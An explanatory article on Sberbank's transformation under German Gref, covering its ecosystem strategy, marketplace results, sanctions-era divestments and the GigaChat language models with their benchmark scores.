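# German Gref's campaign to turn Sberbank into a technology and AI company

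## What did Gref say Sberbank should become?

Sberbank is Russia's largest bank and grew out of the Soviet Union's state savings banks. German Gref, a former economy minister, has run it since November 2007. In September 2020 he rebranded the whole group as Sber, dropping the word "bank", and two months later he told investors that it had become a technology company. At the time, he meant a company that would sell groceries, films, taxi rides, smart speakers and cloud storage to its existing bank customers. The emphasis has since moved to artificial intelligence (AI).

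Gref (born 1964) trained as a lawyer and worked in the St Petersburg city government in the 1990s, where he became an ally of Vladimir Putin. He was Putin's minister of economic development and trade from 2000 to 2007 and was known as a liberal reformer. At Sberbank he began with conventional restructuring. FinTech Futures' *Case study* reports that the back office shrank from 58,000 people in 2008 to 10,000. He also bought banks abroad and paid $1 billion for the investment bank Troika Dialog. Investors approved, and in early 2013 the shares traded at about 1.4 times book value, a higher valuation than JPMorgan's or Wells Fargo's, according to *Sberbank*, a profile in the finance magazine Euromoney.

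Neither kind of purchase achieved much. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, US and EU sanctions cut the bank's access to Western capital markets. By 2016, Gref was calling Troika a "historical business", according to The Moscow Times (2017). David Rafalovsky, who became chief technology officer in 2017, said the foreign banks had not lost money but offered little growth (FinTech Futures, *Sber talks Big Tech strategy two years on from Yandex rebuff*).

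Sberbank's *Annual Report 2020* lists 98.9 million active retail clients, 14,162 branches and 286,000 employees, 40,000 of them IT engineers. *Sberbank's Big Plan to Become Russia's Consumer Goliath Takes Shape* (Cordell, 2020) adds that more than 80% of Russian adults were clients, and that the bank held almost half of the country's deposits and issued more mortgages than every other Russian bank combined. The state owned 50% plus one share through the Finance Ministry, and foreign institutions held another 43.5%. Gref therefore answered to both the government and international fund managers, and both come up in arguments about his motives.

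### The ecosystem idea

In January 2016, Gref warned the Gaidar Forum, a yearly economics conference in Moscow, that Russia had lost to its competitors and faced "technological subjugation", according to The Moscow Times' *'Downshifter' Russia Is Losing Global Competition, Warns State Bank Chief* (2016). That September, he told Prime Minister Dmitry Medvedev that Sberbank's real competitors were the big internet platforms rather than other banks, and that it had five years to start innovating "or we risk being out of the market", as quoted in The Moscow Times' *CEO of Russia's Sberbank Warns of Google, Yandex Competition* (2016). In December 2017, he said that Google and Amazon "are competing already", according to TASS's *Sberbank’s CEO names Google, Amazon bank’s competitors* (2017).

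The same month he presented a strategy for 2018–2020 to investors. In his slides, which Sberbank (2017) published in Russian, he described the company as no longer only a bank, and the managers wore polo shirts and jeans. The main goal in Sberbank's strategy document was to be able to compete with global technology companies while remaining the best bank. Sberbank gave several reasons. Margins in banking were falling, and return on equity (yearly profit as a share of shareholders' capital) at international banks had stayed at about 9%. Companies such as Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent were building what Sberbank called ecosystems, and the bank's working group forecast that these would take about 30% of all revenue worldwide by 2025. Tougher sanctions were also possible, and Sberbank listed entering new non-banking markets as one way to soften the effects of a bad economy.

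"Ecosystem" became Sber's word for a set of services beyond banking (shopping, delivery, media, health, cloud) offered to the same customers. Gref told investors in November 2020 that the high-margin financial business gave the group the means to invest in its other businesses, according to the transcript in GuruFocus' *Sberbank Rossii PAO Investor Day* (2020). The financial business had earned 845 billion roubles in 2019.

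A new service normally has to find users through advertising, but Sber could reach them through its banking app, which 32 million people opened daily, and its branches, where 3.7 million clients bought a non-financial service in 2020. A single login, SberID, worked across the services, and the SberPrime subscription bundled several of them for 199 roubles a month. "The ecosystem works because you can offer bundles," Rafalovsky told FinTech Futures.

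A customer who gets films, taxi discounts and free delivery through Sber has more reason to keep a salary account there. These services also produce data about the customer. Sberbank says its SberProfile store gathers information on each client that goes well beyond finances. The bank uses AI models to predict from this data what the client may want and choose the next product to offer. It expected the personalised offers it made in 2020 to bring in 75 billion roubles over the life of the products sold. Part of that is banking income, which can pay for more services.

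Alexandra Buriko, then chief financial officer, offered some evidence that the non-financial services helped the banking business. She said in Euromoney's *Sberbank targets e-commerce dominance* that financial services grew faster where more clients used the non-financial ones. The bank also reported that clients who first came through a non-financial service went on to buy more than those who came for a bank product. This evidence is limited because people who join a bank through a delivery app may be younger and readier to buy online anyway, and the comparison cannot separate this from any effect of the ecosystem.

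### The partnership with Yandex

The plan needed an online shop, and Gref first tried to get one through Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine. Sberbank and Yandex had been close since 2009, when Sberbank acquired a golden share in Yandex (a single share with special veto rights). In 2017 they agreed to run the shopping site Yandex Market as a joint venture with equal stakes. Sberbank put in 30 billion roubles (about $500 million), which *Yandex and Sberbank Finalize Divorce* (Henni, 2020) calls the largest capital injection Russian e-commerce had seen. In late 2018 the venture opened two more marketplaces, Beru for domestic sales and Bringly for goods from abroad, but Bringly closed a year later.

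Relations between Sberbank and Yandex had already soured. In 2018 Sberbank offered to buy a controlling stake in Yandex itself, but Arkady Volozh, its co-founder and main shareholder, refused. Gref turned to Yandex's rival Mail.Ru, owner of the social network VKontakte, and in July 2019 Sberbank and Mail.Ru set up a joint venture in taxis and food delivery. That November, Sberbank said it would give up its golden share in Yandex.

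In June 2020 the partners divided their joint businesses. Yandex paid 42 billion roubles ($590 million) for Sberbank's 45% of Yandex Market, and Sberbank paid about 2.4 billion roubles ($34 million) for Yandex's 25% of the payment service Yandex Money. Lev Khasis, Gref's first deputy, explained in FinTech Futures' *Sberbank drops the “bank” from its name to take on tech firms* that the two ecosystems had begun to compete. Henni puts Sberbank's return on Yandex Market at 12.6%, evidently a yearly rate, which was a little under the 14% the bank earned on its own business. But Sberbank had spent three years on the venture and lost its place in online retail.

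Two other approaches also failed, one to the Chinese group Alibaba and one for a 30% stake in the Russian retailer Ozon. According to the FPRI, an American foreign-policy institute, Khasis concluded that Sberbank must have full control of the companies it invests in and build them into its own ecosystem. Sberbank promptly took a majority stake in SberMarket, the grocery platform it had shared with Mail.Ru.

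### The rebrand of September 2020

On 24 September 2020 Gref presented the new brand at an online show modelled on Apple's product launches. *Russia's Sberbank Unveils Sweeping Transformation Into Tech Company* (Cordell, 2020) lists a TV box, a smart speaker with a screen, a family of voice assistants called Salute, the payment service SberPay, an app store and the SberPrime subscription. New branches would have cash machines that recognised faces and could order a taxi. The rebrand was to cost 2.5 billion roubles ($32 million) and take up to six years. Sberbank's shares fell 0.8% after the presentation.

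Rafalovsky supplied the phrase that stuck when he said in Reuters' *'We're a tech company'* (2020), "We believe we are a technology company with a banking license." He called the spending on devices and services huge but would not give a figure. He also conceded that most customers still thought of Sberbank mainly as a bank.

On 30 November Gref told investors, "We have become a technology company." In his letter in the annual report, he wrote that this had been the key goal of the previous strategy, that the bank had achieved it, and that clients, partners and shareholders now saw the bank that way. The claim about clients is hard to reconcile with what his technology chief had said in September. Gref also overstated the earlier goal, which in the 2017 document was only to be able to compete with technology companies.

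Sberbank's revenue from non-financial business rose from 26.4 billion roubles in 2019 to 71.4 billion in 2020, partly because it bought companies such as the mapping service 2GIS. That was still only about 1% of the group's revenue, according to *Russia's Sberbank targets half of revenue from non-banking by 2030*, a Reuters report published in Business Recorder just before the investor day.

### The targets

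On 30 November and 1 December 2020, Gref set out a strategy to the end of 2023, with some aims for 2030. It centred on online retail. Sber planned to open its own marketplace during 2021 and measure it by gross merchandise value (GMV), the total value of goods sold through the site, which is larger than the site's own revenue. Several outlets reported the targets, but not always the same ones. The fullest account besides Cordell's is the Reuters report by Ostroukh, Marrow and Voronova.

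| Measure | Target | Due | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank among Russian online retailers | Top three, then first | 2023, then about 2030 | Cordell; FPRI |
| GMV of the new marketplace | 500 billion roubles ($6.6 billion) | 2023 | Cordell |
| Non-financial share of the group | 5% of profit | 2023 | Cordell |
| The same, in other reports | 5% of revenue | 2023 | Ostroukh and colleagues; FPRI |
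| Non-financial share of group income | 20–30% | 2030 | Cordell; FPRI |
| The same, in another report | 60% of revenue | 2030 | Ostroukh and colleagues |
| Staff still working in banking | 77% | 2023 | Cordell |
| Non-financial investment | 4% of the bank's equity | 2023 | Cordell |
| Growth of non-financial revenue | More than 100% a year | 2021–2023 | Sberbank |
| Consumer services | Break even | 2023 | Euromoney |
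| Return on equity | Above 17% | 2023 | Sberbank |

The 5% was probably a share of revenue. Khasis described it that way at the investor day, and Buriko expected the consumer services only to break even by 2023. If the 5% had meant profit, cloud and other business services would have had to earn a twentieth of the profit of Russia's most profitable bank. The 2030 figures of 20–30% and 60% may differ because they measure different things. A retailer's revenue includes the full price of the goods it resells, so a low-margin retail business can supply more than half of a group's revenue but much less of its net operating income.

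The growth target implied doubling non-financial revenue three times, to roughly 570 billion roubles in 2023. The marketplace target was more ambitious still, because the marketplace did not yet exist. No Russian online retailer had sold 500 billion roubles' worth of goods in a year, though the market leader, Wildberries, looked likely to do so in 2020, and forecasters expected Ozon to pass that mark in 2022. Sberbank expected the whole market to reach 4 trillion roubles by 2023, so its target amounted to an eighth of the market, about the share that Wildberries then held. Sberbank had not settled how to reach the target. Khasis ruled out large acquisitions, but some weeks later Buriko told Euromoney that the bank was considering them.

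The ecosystem's expected cost was small relative to the bank's profits. Andrey Mikhailov, an analyst at the brokerage Sova Capital, estimated that it would cost 220 billion roubles, or about $3 billion, over three years. Analysts expected the bank to make $30 billion in profit over the same period and pay out half of it in dividends.

AI played a secondary role in this. Sberbank's *Investor Day Presentation* calls being "AI-native" a crucial condition for greater efficiency, but only on one slide, well after those on e-commerce.

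### Motives and doubts

Gref's favourite argument appealed to national interest. He told reporters that Google, Alibaba and Facebook were all planning financial services, and that "either Russia can feed foreign ecosystems or we can develop domestic ones." He added that Amazon and Alibaba had closed the American and Chinese markets to newcomers, while Russian online retail was still split among many sellers but would not stay that way for long.

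Analysts mostly saw the ecosystem as a way for Sberbank to keep its customers. Mikhail Shlemov of VTB Capital called it "largely a client retention tool" in The Moscow Times' *Yandex vs. Sberbank*, and pointed to the low price of SberPrime. Alexander Malis, a telecoms businessman, thought the new services were unlikely to win new customers but likely to tie existing ones more closely to Sberbank. The threat of losing customers looked real that week because Yandex had just agreed to buy the online bank Tinkoff, though the deal later collapsed. Shlemov had a conflict of interest, since VTB was Sberbank's main state-owned rival and VTB Capital had bought a stake in Yandex that summer.

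Gref denied that the plan was defensive. "We are not defensive, we are offensive," he said, adding that Sber was succeeding in other companies' markets. But his own speeches in 2016 and 2017 had been about a bank that might be driven out of its market. After the investor day, Buriko still told Euromoney that Sberbank had to play "on a broader field" because technology companies were moving into finance. Elena Tsareva, an analyst at the brokerage BCS, also saw pressure from within banking. With Russia's key interest rate at a record low of 4.25%, she asked Reuters how anyone could earn money from banking alone. The plan probably began as a defensive move and became more ambitious over time.

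Investors have long paid less for Russian companies than for similar ones elsewhere. Euromoney's *Sberbank*, written after the investor day, suggested that Gref also hoped to escape this "Russia discount" by having the market value Sber as a technology company. The presentation supported this reading. It compared parts of the group with Amazon, Netflix and Alibaba, and included a short comic film that ended with one swan telling another how wise it had been to buy Sber shares in 2020. Gref also wanted the non-financial businesses to be worth as much as the bank by the end of the decade.

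Gref spoke openly about Sberbank's service to the state. "Sber is a support for the government to develop the economy," he said at the same event. Cordell observed that the Kremlin owned less of the internet business than of other large industries, and that a commanding role for Sberbank would partly change this.

Doubts about whether the bank could carry out the plan were harder to answer. It had recently missed several goals of its previous strategy. Return on equity was 16.1% in 2020 against a target of 20%, partly because of the pandemic, and the bank did not reach the yearly profit of 1 trillion roubles it had hoped for. For political reasons, it also had to keep its costly branches. Mikhailov thought a marketplace built from scratch would struggle to reach the size it needed, but he thought it was worth trying. Natalia Berezina of the bank Uralsib warned that Sberbank would fall behind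 if it did nothing. Others asked whether managers would neglect the business that earned nearly all the profit. Gref replied that the financial and non-financial sides strengthened each other, and that three years was too short to judge by.

Analysts at Alfa Bank, a private competitor, worried about how much the drive into technology depended on Gref. They wrote that it came from the top and might not outlast his term, which ran to 2023. Gref told investors that if the bank had not tried, he would want to know why as a shareholder. He said the benefits could not always be measured, and that sometimes one had only "a gut feeling".

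## What became of the consumer businesses?

Sber missed its two main retail targets for 2023, which were a top-three place for its marketplace and sales of 500 billion roubles. The marketplace came fourth and sold roughly 300 billion roubles' worth of goods. Sber later cut its spending on the marketplace, which fell to 38th among Russian online shops in 2025. The group's other non-financial businesses bring in a lot of revenue but together lose money. In November 2026 Gref told investors that he would give up the ones with no prospect of profit.

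### The marketplace

Sber acquired its marketplace by taking over goods.ru, which the electronics retailer M.Video-Eldorado had founded in 2017. It renamed the site SberMegaMarket in April 2021 and later shortened the name to Megamarket. At the time of the first renaming, Lev Khasis said that investment in non-banking projects would rise from 150 billion roubles at the end of 2020 to 300–350 billion by the end of 2023, according to bne IntelliNews. The new target was 6–7% of the bank's equity, up from 4% in the plan five months earlier.

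Goods.ru was a very small competitor. In *Competition factors and market analysis in the Russian universal marketplace sector*, the economist Vertogradov calculated each company's share of sales among Russia's general marketplaces, using yearly rankings from Data Insight, a firm that tracks Russian online retail.

| Share of marketplace sales | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
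| Wildberries | 57.8% | 53.0% | 58.3% | 48.5% | 49.3% |
| Ozon | 27.5% | 29.4% | 28.4% | 35.4% | 37.5% |
| Yandex Market | 6.2% | 8.0% | 8.6% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Megamarket | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 7.1% | 5.1% |
| AliExpress Russia | 6.8% | 7.0% | 2.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

For two years Megamarket grew at about the same rate as the market. Then in 2023 its GMV grew by 417%, according to Data Insight (2024). The company attributed this to storing goods in its own warehouses and signing up more sellers.

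Statista puts Wildberries' 2023 sales at 2,143.7 billion roubles. Combined with the shares Vertogradov gives, that implies about 314 billion for Megamarket, or 63% of the target. Yandex Market, in which Sberbank had sold its stake in 2020, took the third place that Sber wanted.

Megamarket did not reach 500 billion roubles in 2024 either. It took 39.8 million orders that year at an average of 8,610 roubles, or about 343 billion in total. bne IntelliNews' *RuNet grows 40% in 2024 to $250bn, driven by e-commerce and AI* puts Wildberries' 2024 GMV at around 4.1 trillion roubles, higher than Vertogradov's data would suggest. Even on that basis, Megamarket's share would be worth only about 424 billion.

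Gref had warned about foreign ecosystems, but AliExpress, the one large foreign marketplace, had almost disappeared by 2023, and Russian companies took its place. Most of the gains went to Ozon, which had been selling online for far longer than Sber.

Megamarket's collapse came in 2025. Sostav.ru's *Продажи «Мегамаркета» сократились втрое* (2026) reports Data Insight's figures:

| Megamarket | 2024 | 2025 |
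|---|---|---|
| Orders | 39.8 million | 4.08 million |
| Monthly users | 16.7 million | 6.8 million |
| Daily users | 1.7 million | 44,000 |
| Rank among online shops | 4th | 38th |

Ozon had 84 million monthly users in 2025, Wildberries 81 million and Yandex Market 44 million. Megamarket took 620,000 orders in the first four months of 2026, a third as many as in the same period a year earlier.

These figures first appeared in *Маркетплейс упустил взрывной рост* (2026), an article in the Moscow business daily Коммерсантъ. The article's summary gives a threefold fall over the whole year, to 4 million orders. That would mean 12 million orders in 2024, far too few for a 5.1% market share, so the tenfold fall is more likely to be right.

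If the average order stayed the same, Megamarket sold about 35 billion roubles' worth of goods in 2025. Sber and the analytics service MPSTATS expected Russian online retail to reach 15.2 trillion roubles that year, according to TASS's *Online retail market in Russia to reach $187.0 bln by year-end* (2025). That would give Megamarket about 0.2% of the market, whereas the 2020 plan had implied an eighth.

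Analysts blame Sber's decision to invest less. From the start of 2025, Megamarket stopped developing more than 11 warehouses, along with its own pick-up points and parcel lockers. It handed express delivery to Samokat, another Sber company, and sent other orders through the pick-up points of the courier firm CDEK. Коммерсантъ adds that Megamarket barred sellers from delivering from their own warehouses and reduced buyers' cashback.

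The cashback may have mattered a great deal. The average order on Megamarket was worth about ten times the 870-rouble average on Wildberries, and people spending that much had good reason to go wherever the discount was biggest. Vertogradov had given Megamarket four points out of five for pricing, logistics, marketing and technology, and saw no significant gap between it and the leaders. But his scores did not measure how far its position depended on Sber's money.

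Megamarket's record also weakens the idea that Sber could easily reach shoppers through its bank. The number of people who opened Megamarket at least once a month in 2025 equalled about 7% of the bank's active retail clients in 2020.

Megamarket is still operating. In September 2026 Megamarket, Samokat and the grocery service Kuper launched a joint account for advertisers, according to CNews' *Крупные e-commerce-площадки объединили рекламные возможности в едином личном кабинете* (2026).

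### What the sanctions of 2022 changed

Sber had begun to cut back before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021 Gref said, "We limit the range of what we do," as quoted in ICT.Moscow's *Sberbank to Sell Part of its Ecosystem within Two Years* (2021). Sber had already sold some businesses, planned to sell more within two years and wanted to list others on the stock exchange. Its non-financial business had lost 13 billion roubles in the third quarter. The central bank was also planning rules for ecosystems because it thought the uncontrolled growth of ecosystems built on banks could be dangerous.

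In April 2021, bne IntelliNews reported that Sber and Mail.Ru would break up their $1.6 billion joint venture in taxis and food delivery, less than two years after setting it up. It said Sber's alliances reportedly kept failing because Sber insisted on being the dominant partner.

In April 2022 the United States imposed full blocking sanctions on Sberbank and 42 of its subsidiaries, freezing their American assets and banning business with them. The group's profit for the year fell by 78.3% to 270.5 billion roubles, according to The Moscow Times (2023). On 19 May Sberbank announced that it no longer owned five of its technology companies, which Reuters' *Russia’s Sberbank divests some non-core assets* (2022) lists:

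- Okko, a film streaming service
- Zvuk, a music streaming service
- SberCloud, which rents out computing power
- Evotor, which makes online tills
- Speech Technology Center, a leading developer of biometric technology

Sber sold most of them to Noviye Vozmozhnosti ("New Opportunities"), a company about two months old. It described the sale as part of a strategy update and said the price was fair, but did not disclose it. The Moscow Times (2022) reported that Okko's acting head had assured partners that the new owner had no connection with Sber and was not under US or EU sanctions. Denis Kuskov, head of the research agency Telecom Daily, thought the deal was "probably needed solely to circumvent sanctions", because the buyer was so obscure.

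According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2022), a Washington think tank, the buyer's owner, Tatiana Portnykh, had worked for a stock-transfer agency and also owned four similar companies, each with 10,000 roubles of authorised capital. FDD also cites a source of the Russian news outlet RBC, who said that sanctions endangered the companies because they all worked with foreign suppliers.

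Kuskov's explanation is more convincing than Sber's. Gref had already planned to sell some businesses, but a planned sale is unlikely to have gone to a two-month-old company with an unknown owner. Sberbank also said it would continue joint marketing and operations with the companies it had sold, so the deal may have changed their legal ownership more than the way they worked. Sber's retreat from cloud computing, at least, was brief, since by 2026 Gref was promising to expand there.

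Sanctions explain much less of what happened to the marketplace. Megamarket had its best year in 2023, when sanctions were already in force, and collapsed two years later after Sber reduced its funding.

### Revenue, costs and the 2020 targets

Sberbank's accounts group its non-financial activities under non-core revenue and non-core costs. Коммерсантъ's *Без ума от интеллекта* (2026) gives both for the first nine months of each of the last two years.

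| January–September | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-core revenue | about 405 billion roubles | 419.3 billion |
| Non-core costs | 517 billion | almost 536 billion |
| Gap | about 112 billion | about 117 billion |
| Spent per rouble earned | 1.28 | 1.28 |

Revenue grew by 3.5% and costs by slightly more, so growth is not bringing these businesses closer to profit. In 2026 they lost an average of 13 billion roubles a month, as much as Sber lost in one quarter of 2021, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same activities.

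The bank can easily afford this. Its net profit for the same nine months was 1,529.9 billion roubles, according to the results statement reprinted in В городе N's *Результаты работы Группы Сбер по МСФО за 9 месяцев 2026 года* (2026), and the gap equals about 7.6% of that. Both sets of figures follow international accounting standards (IFRS). Without the gap, return on equity would have been at most 25.8% instead of 24.0%, and probably a little lower, because the gap is measured before tax.

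The two accounting lines combine businesses as different as grocery delivery and cloud computing, so some may be profitable while others lose a lot of money. The lines also leave out any benefit to the bank itself, because Sberbank reports income from client loyalty and shopping data under banking.

These hidden benefits could in principle cover the loss. Over a full year the gap would be about 156 billion roubles, or nearly 1,600 roubles for each of the 98.9 million clients the bank had in 2020. If only one client in five used the services regularly, each would have to bring the bank almost 8,000 roubles of extra profit a year. The evidence Sberbank offered in 2020 does not show an effect that large.

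Most of the targets from 2020 now have a clear result.

| Target | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Top three in online retail by 2023 | Megamarket fourth among marketplaces | Missed |
| Marketplace GMV of 500 billion roubles in 2023 | About 314 billion | Missed |
| Non-financial revenue doubling every year, to roughly 570 billion in 2023 | About 560 billion a year at the 2026 rate | Almost reached, three years late |
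| Consumer services breaking even by 2023 | Non-core costs 28% above revenue in 2025 and 2026 | No sign of it by 2026 |
| First place in online retail by about 2030 | 38th in 2025 | Dropped in practice |
| Return on equity above 17% in 2023 | 24.0% in January–September 2026 | Exceeded since |

The first target may have covered all of Sber's online retail, including groceries, which would have brought Sber closer to Yandex Market. But Yandex delivered groceries too, so counting them might not have changed the ranking. Sber has clearly beaten only one target in the table, return on equity, and it did so through banking, since the non-core businesses lowered the group's profit.

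### The exits of November 2026

When he presented Sber's 2027–2029 strategy on 12 November 2026, Gref said the company would leave businesses that do not become profitable in the medium term and continue to subsidise only "those that are strategic for us".

Gref's main example was warehouses. He said in Lenta.ru's *Греф рассказал о продаже складов Сбера маркетплейсам* (2026) that Sber had owned "a huge number" of them and that they had been a major source of its losses. He wanted to transfer or sell all the unneeded ones to marketplaces by the end of the year.

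Коммерсантъ's *«Сбер» решил продать маркетплейсам 700 тыс. кв. м складов* (2026) cites a market source who said about 700,000 square metres of warehouse space were for sale, mostly outside Moscow. At the average Russian price of 70,000–90,000 roubles per square metre, the sale would raise 49–63 billion roubles. That would cover the non-core gap for only four or five months, but the sale should also end the running costs of the empty space. Sber hopes to get 15–25% more than the borrowed money it put into the buildings. The total area is uncertain, with outside experts' estimates in ПРАЙМ's *Сбербанк может продать маркетплейсам до миллиона "квадратов" складов* (2026) ranging from hundreds of thousands of square metres to more than a million.

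Analysts suspect that regulation also played a part. The central bank plans to limit banks' non-core assets from April 2027, with a cap of 25% of a bank's capital by 2031. A bank above the limit might have to lend less, which could cost Sberbank far more than the warehouses do, because it earns its profit from banking. Gref's explanation and the analysts' are compatible, since a bank facing such a limit would have good reason to sell loss-making buildings first.

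The sale also changes Sberbank's relationship with the companies it once hoped to overtake. In September 2026 Gref promised that Sberbank would do all it could to help Wildberries and Ozon remain stable, according to *"Сбер" намерен продать все ненужные склады маркетплейсам* (Белкин, 2026). Sberbank has lent money to marketplaces, so it has a direct interest in their survival.

Gref wants to strengthen Sber's position in cloud computing by building data centres faster and perhaps buying other companies. The day before the investor event, he predicted that the "most unexpected competitor" to marketplaces would be an AI agent that compares offers across sites for the shopper and buys directly from sellers. He expected platforms built around human attention to then lose to those that machines can read easily.

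Having an AI assistant choose goods for customers would suit Sber, which failed to attract enough shoppers to its own site but has the means to develop such an assistant. Someone would still have to store and deliver the goods, though, and Sber is selling many of its warehouses to the companies that already do this on the largest scale.

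## What AI products has Sber built, and how good are they?

Sber's main AI product is GigaChat, a family of large language models and the chatbot built on them. Sber released the newest version, GigaChat 4, on 26 November 2026. In Sber's own tests, it is close to good foreign models at short programming tasks but well behind DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, on hard academic questions and long software projects. Sber appears to have trained it from scratch but took much of the design from DeepSeek.

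### Salute and the devices

Sber's first AI products for consumers were devices launched in 2020. SberPortal was a smart speaker with a screen that responded to speech and gestures, and SberBox connected a television to streaming services. The Salute assistants ran on both devices and in Sber's mobile apps. Users could talk to three characters, which Sberbank described to Reuters as "cultured Sber, cheerful Joy and pedantic Athena". Sber said it had emphasized emotional attachment more than Apple or Amazon had. EWDN's *Sberbank unveils sweeping transformation into tech company* reports that Salute was also meant to control smart homes, as Amazon's Alexa does.

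Voice assistants of that generation turned speech into text, matched the request to a known command and ran the program for it. A different character could change the style of the replies, but the assistant could do more only if someone wrote more programs. Sber hoped outside developers would write them and offer them through its app store, SmartMarket. It gave developers coding tools and took a share of revenue only from apps that charged money. But developers had little reason to write for devices that few people owned, and Yandex had been selling speakers with its own assistant, Alice, since 2018. Mail.Ru and the mobile operator MTS also sold smart speakers.

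Sber still makes devices. In November 2026 it launched a portable AI speaker and televisions with GigaChat, according to the business daily Vedomosti. A language model suits such products better than the old method because it can answer requests that developers didn't foresee.

### GigaChat's versions

Sber launched GigaChat in 2023. *GigaChat Family* (2025) describes the methods of the GigaChat team, which worked at SaluteDevices (formerly SberDevices). A language model's size is usually given in parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the file of these numbers, called the model's weights, can run and modify the model on their own computers.

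| Version | Date | Parameters | Used for each token | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 2 Max | March 2025 | Not published | Not published | Closed |
| GigaChat-A3B | By June 2025 | 20 billion | 3.3 billion | Public |
| GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | November 2025 | 702 billion | 36 billion | Public |
| GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | March 2026 | 702 billion | 36 billion | Public |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | July 2026 | 432 billion | 28 billion | Public |
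| GigaChat 4 | November 2026 | 708 billion | 41 billion | Public |
| GigaChat 4 37B | November 2026 | 37 billion | About 4 billion | Public, for non-commercial use |

The figures in the fourth column are much smaller than those in the third because all the models with published sizes use a design called mixture of experts. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an ordinary network, every token passes through all the parameters. In a mixture of experts, most layers contain many smaller networks, called "experts". For each token, a router scores the experts and sends the token to those with the highest scores, and the layer combines their outputs.

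Antipov (2026), in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*, reports that each mixture-of-experts layer in GigaChat 4 uses 8 of 256 experts, plus one shared expert that handles every token. About 6% of the parameters are therefore active at any moment. This saves computing time but not memory, since the computer must hold every expert in case the router picks it. In SaluteDevices' experiments with the 20-billion-parameter model, the design doubled training speed and cut response delay by 40% compared with ordinary models of about 8 billion parameters.

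GigaChat 4 can take in about a million tokens at once, four times as many as GigaChat 3.5. Models normally compare each new token with all the earlier ones, which becomes slow and uses a lot of memory in long documents. *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* (Faisal, 2026) explains that 48 of GigaChat 4's layers instead use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running summary of fixed size. Another 16 use DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which uses only the most relevant earlier passages.

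Users can also choose whether the model answers quickly or reasons first. With GigaChat 3.5, reasoning required a separate model, which Sber released in September 2026 and promoted as the only open Russian model with a reasoning mode, according to Ведомости. Sber's main claim for GigaChat 4 is that it can work as an agent. When software gives it access to files, code and search, it plans a task, carries it out, checks the result and corrects mistakes, for several hours if necessary, according to CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026).

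GigaChat's training data is less Russian than Sber's marketing might suggest. GigaChat-A3B was trained on 9.5 trillion tokens. English made up 64% of the web text that SaluteDevices collected for it, and Russian 26%. The team added scanned books, academic articles and code. For later models, Sber relied heavily on synthetic data (text generated by other models). The model card for *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, a technical description published with the weights, mentions about 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens, including millions of mathematics and programming problems with solutions. For GigaChat 4, Sber raised the planned amount of training text from about 11 trillion to 20 trillion tokens.

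### How much comes from abroad?

Sber's developers, who publish under the name ai-sage, wrote in *GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview (702B-A36B)* that the model was "inspired by DeepSeek V3" but trained from scratch on their own data. They adopted DeepSeek's kind of mixture of experts, its way of compressing the stored record of earlier text, and its method of predicting several tokens at once. The model is also close in size to DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. GigaChat 4 added DeepSeek's sparse attention. DeepSeek had published these methods, so Sber did not need its cooperation.

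Copying a model's design is different from copying its weights. A company that copies the weights can train another developer's finished model a little further and present it as its own, at a small fraction of the cost. AI-Radar's *gigachat rilascia modelli open source ultra 702b e lightning 10b* reports that Sber did not do this, describing GigaChat 3.1 as "not a DeepSeek fine-tune". The different parameter counts support that. Sber has also published intermediate versions from the training of GigaChat 3.5 and 4, so outsiders can look for signs that a model started with knowledge taken from another.

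The synthetic data used to train GigaChat 3.1 may also have come from foreign models. The model card does not name the models that generated it. If they were foreign, GigaChat learned partly from them, even though its weights are Sber's own.

### Test results

In its technical report on GigaChat 4, Sber compares the model with several foreign models whose weights are also public. GigaChat 4's results relative to DeepSeek's vary greatly by task.

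| Test | Task | GigaChat 4 | DeepSeek V4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Completing tasks through a command line | 71.3% | 61.8% |
| DeepSWE | Long software projects | 35.4% | 74.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Hard academic questions | 23.9% | 43.4% |

On Terminal-Bench, GigaChat 4 also nearly matched the Chinese GLM-5.3, at 71.7%, but France's Mistral Large 4 reached 77.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, GigaChat 4 scored 80.9%. Antipov gives 64.7% for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra on the same test, but Sber's model card gives 42.6%. The higher figure probably comes from the reasoning version or a different test set-up, and either would make it hard to tell how much GigaChat 4 improved.

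The low DeepSWE score is the most damaging because Sber presents GigaChat 4 as a model for long independent work. Faisal identifies DeepSeek's model in that test as V4.1 Flash. Its predecessor, V4 Flash, had only 284 billion parameters, so Sber's flagship probably lost to a much smaller model. Faisal also notes that Sber left out Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8, both among the best open-weight models, and that no independent evaluator had tested GigaChat 4 by 28 November.

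In October 2026 Dmitry Solntsev, head of Sberbank's Siberian division, claimed that GigaChat was only about a month behind DeepSeek's latest version, down from a year at the start (Век, *GigaChat отстаёт от DeepSeek всего на месяц заявил президент Сибирского банка Сбербанка*, 2026). Sber's own results also show the gap narrowing. In March 2026 GigaChat 3.1 Ultra averaged higher than a DeepSeek model from a year earlier. In July GigaChat 3.5 Ultra averaged 60.1 points against 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2, which was about seven months old. But GigaChat scored less than half as much as DeepSeek on long software projects, which is too large a difference for a model one month behind.

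Sber has often cited MERA, a set of Russian-language tests. MERA's independence is doubtful because Alena Fenogenova, first author of the paper that introduced it, also belongs to GigaChat's evaluation team. Developers tend to improve what they measure, and people who design a test know well what earns a high score, so the overlap could favor GigaChat without anyone manipulating the scores.

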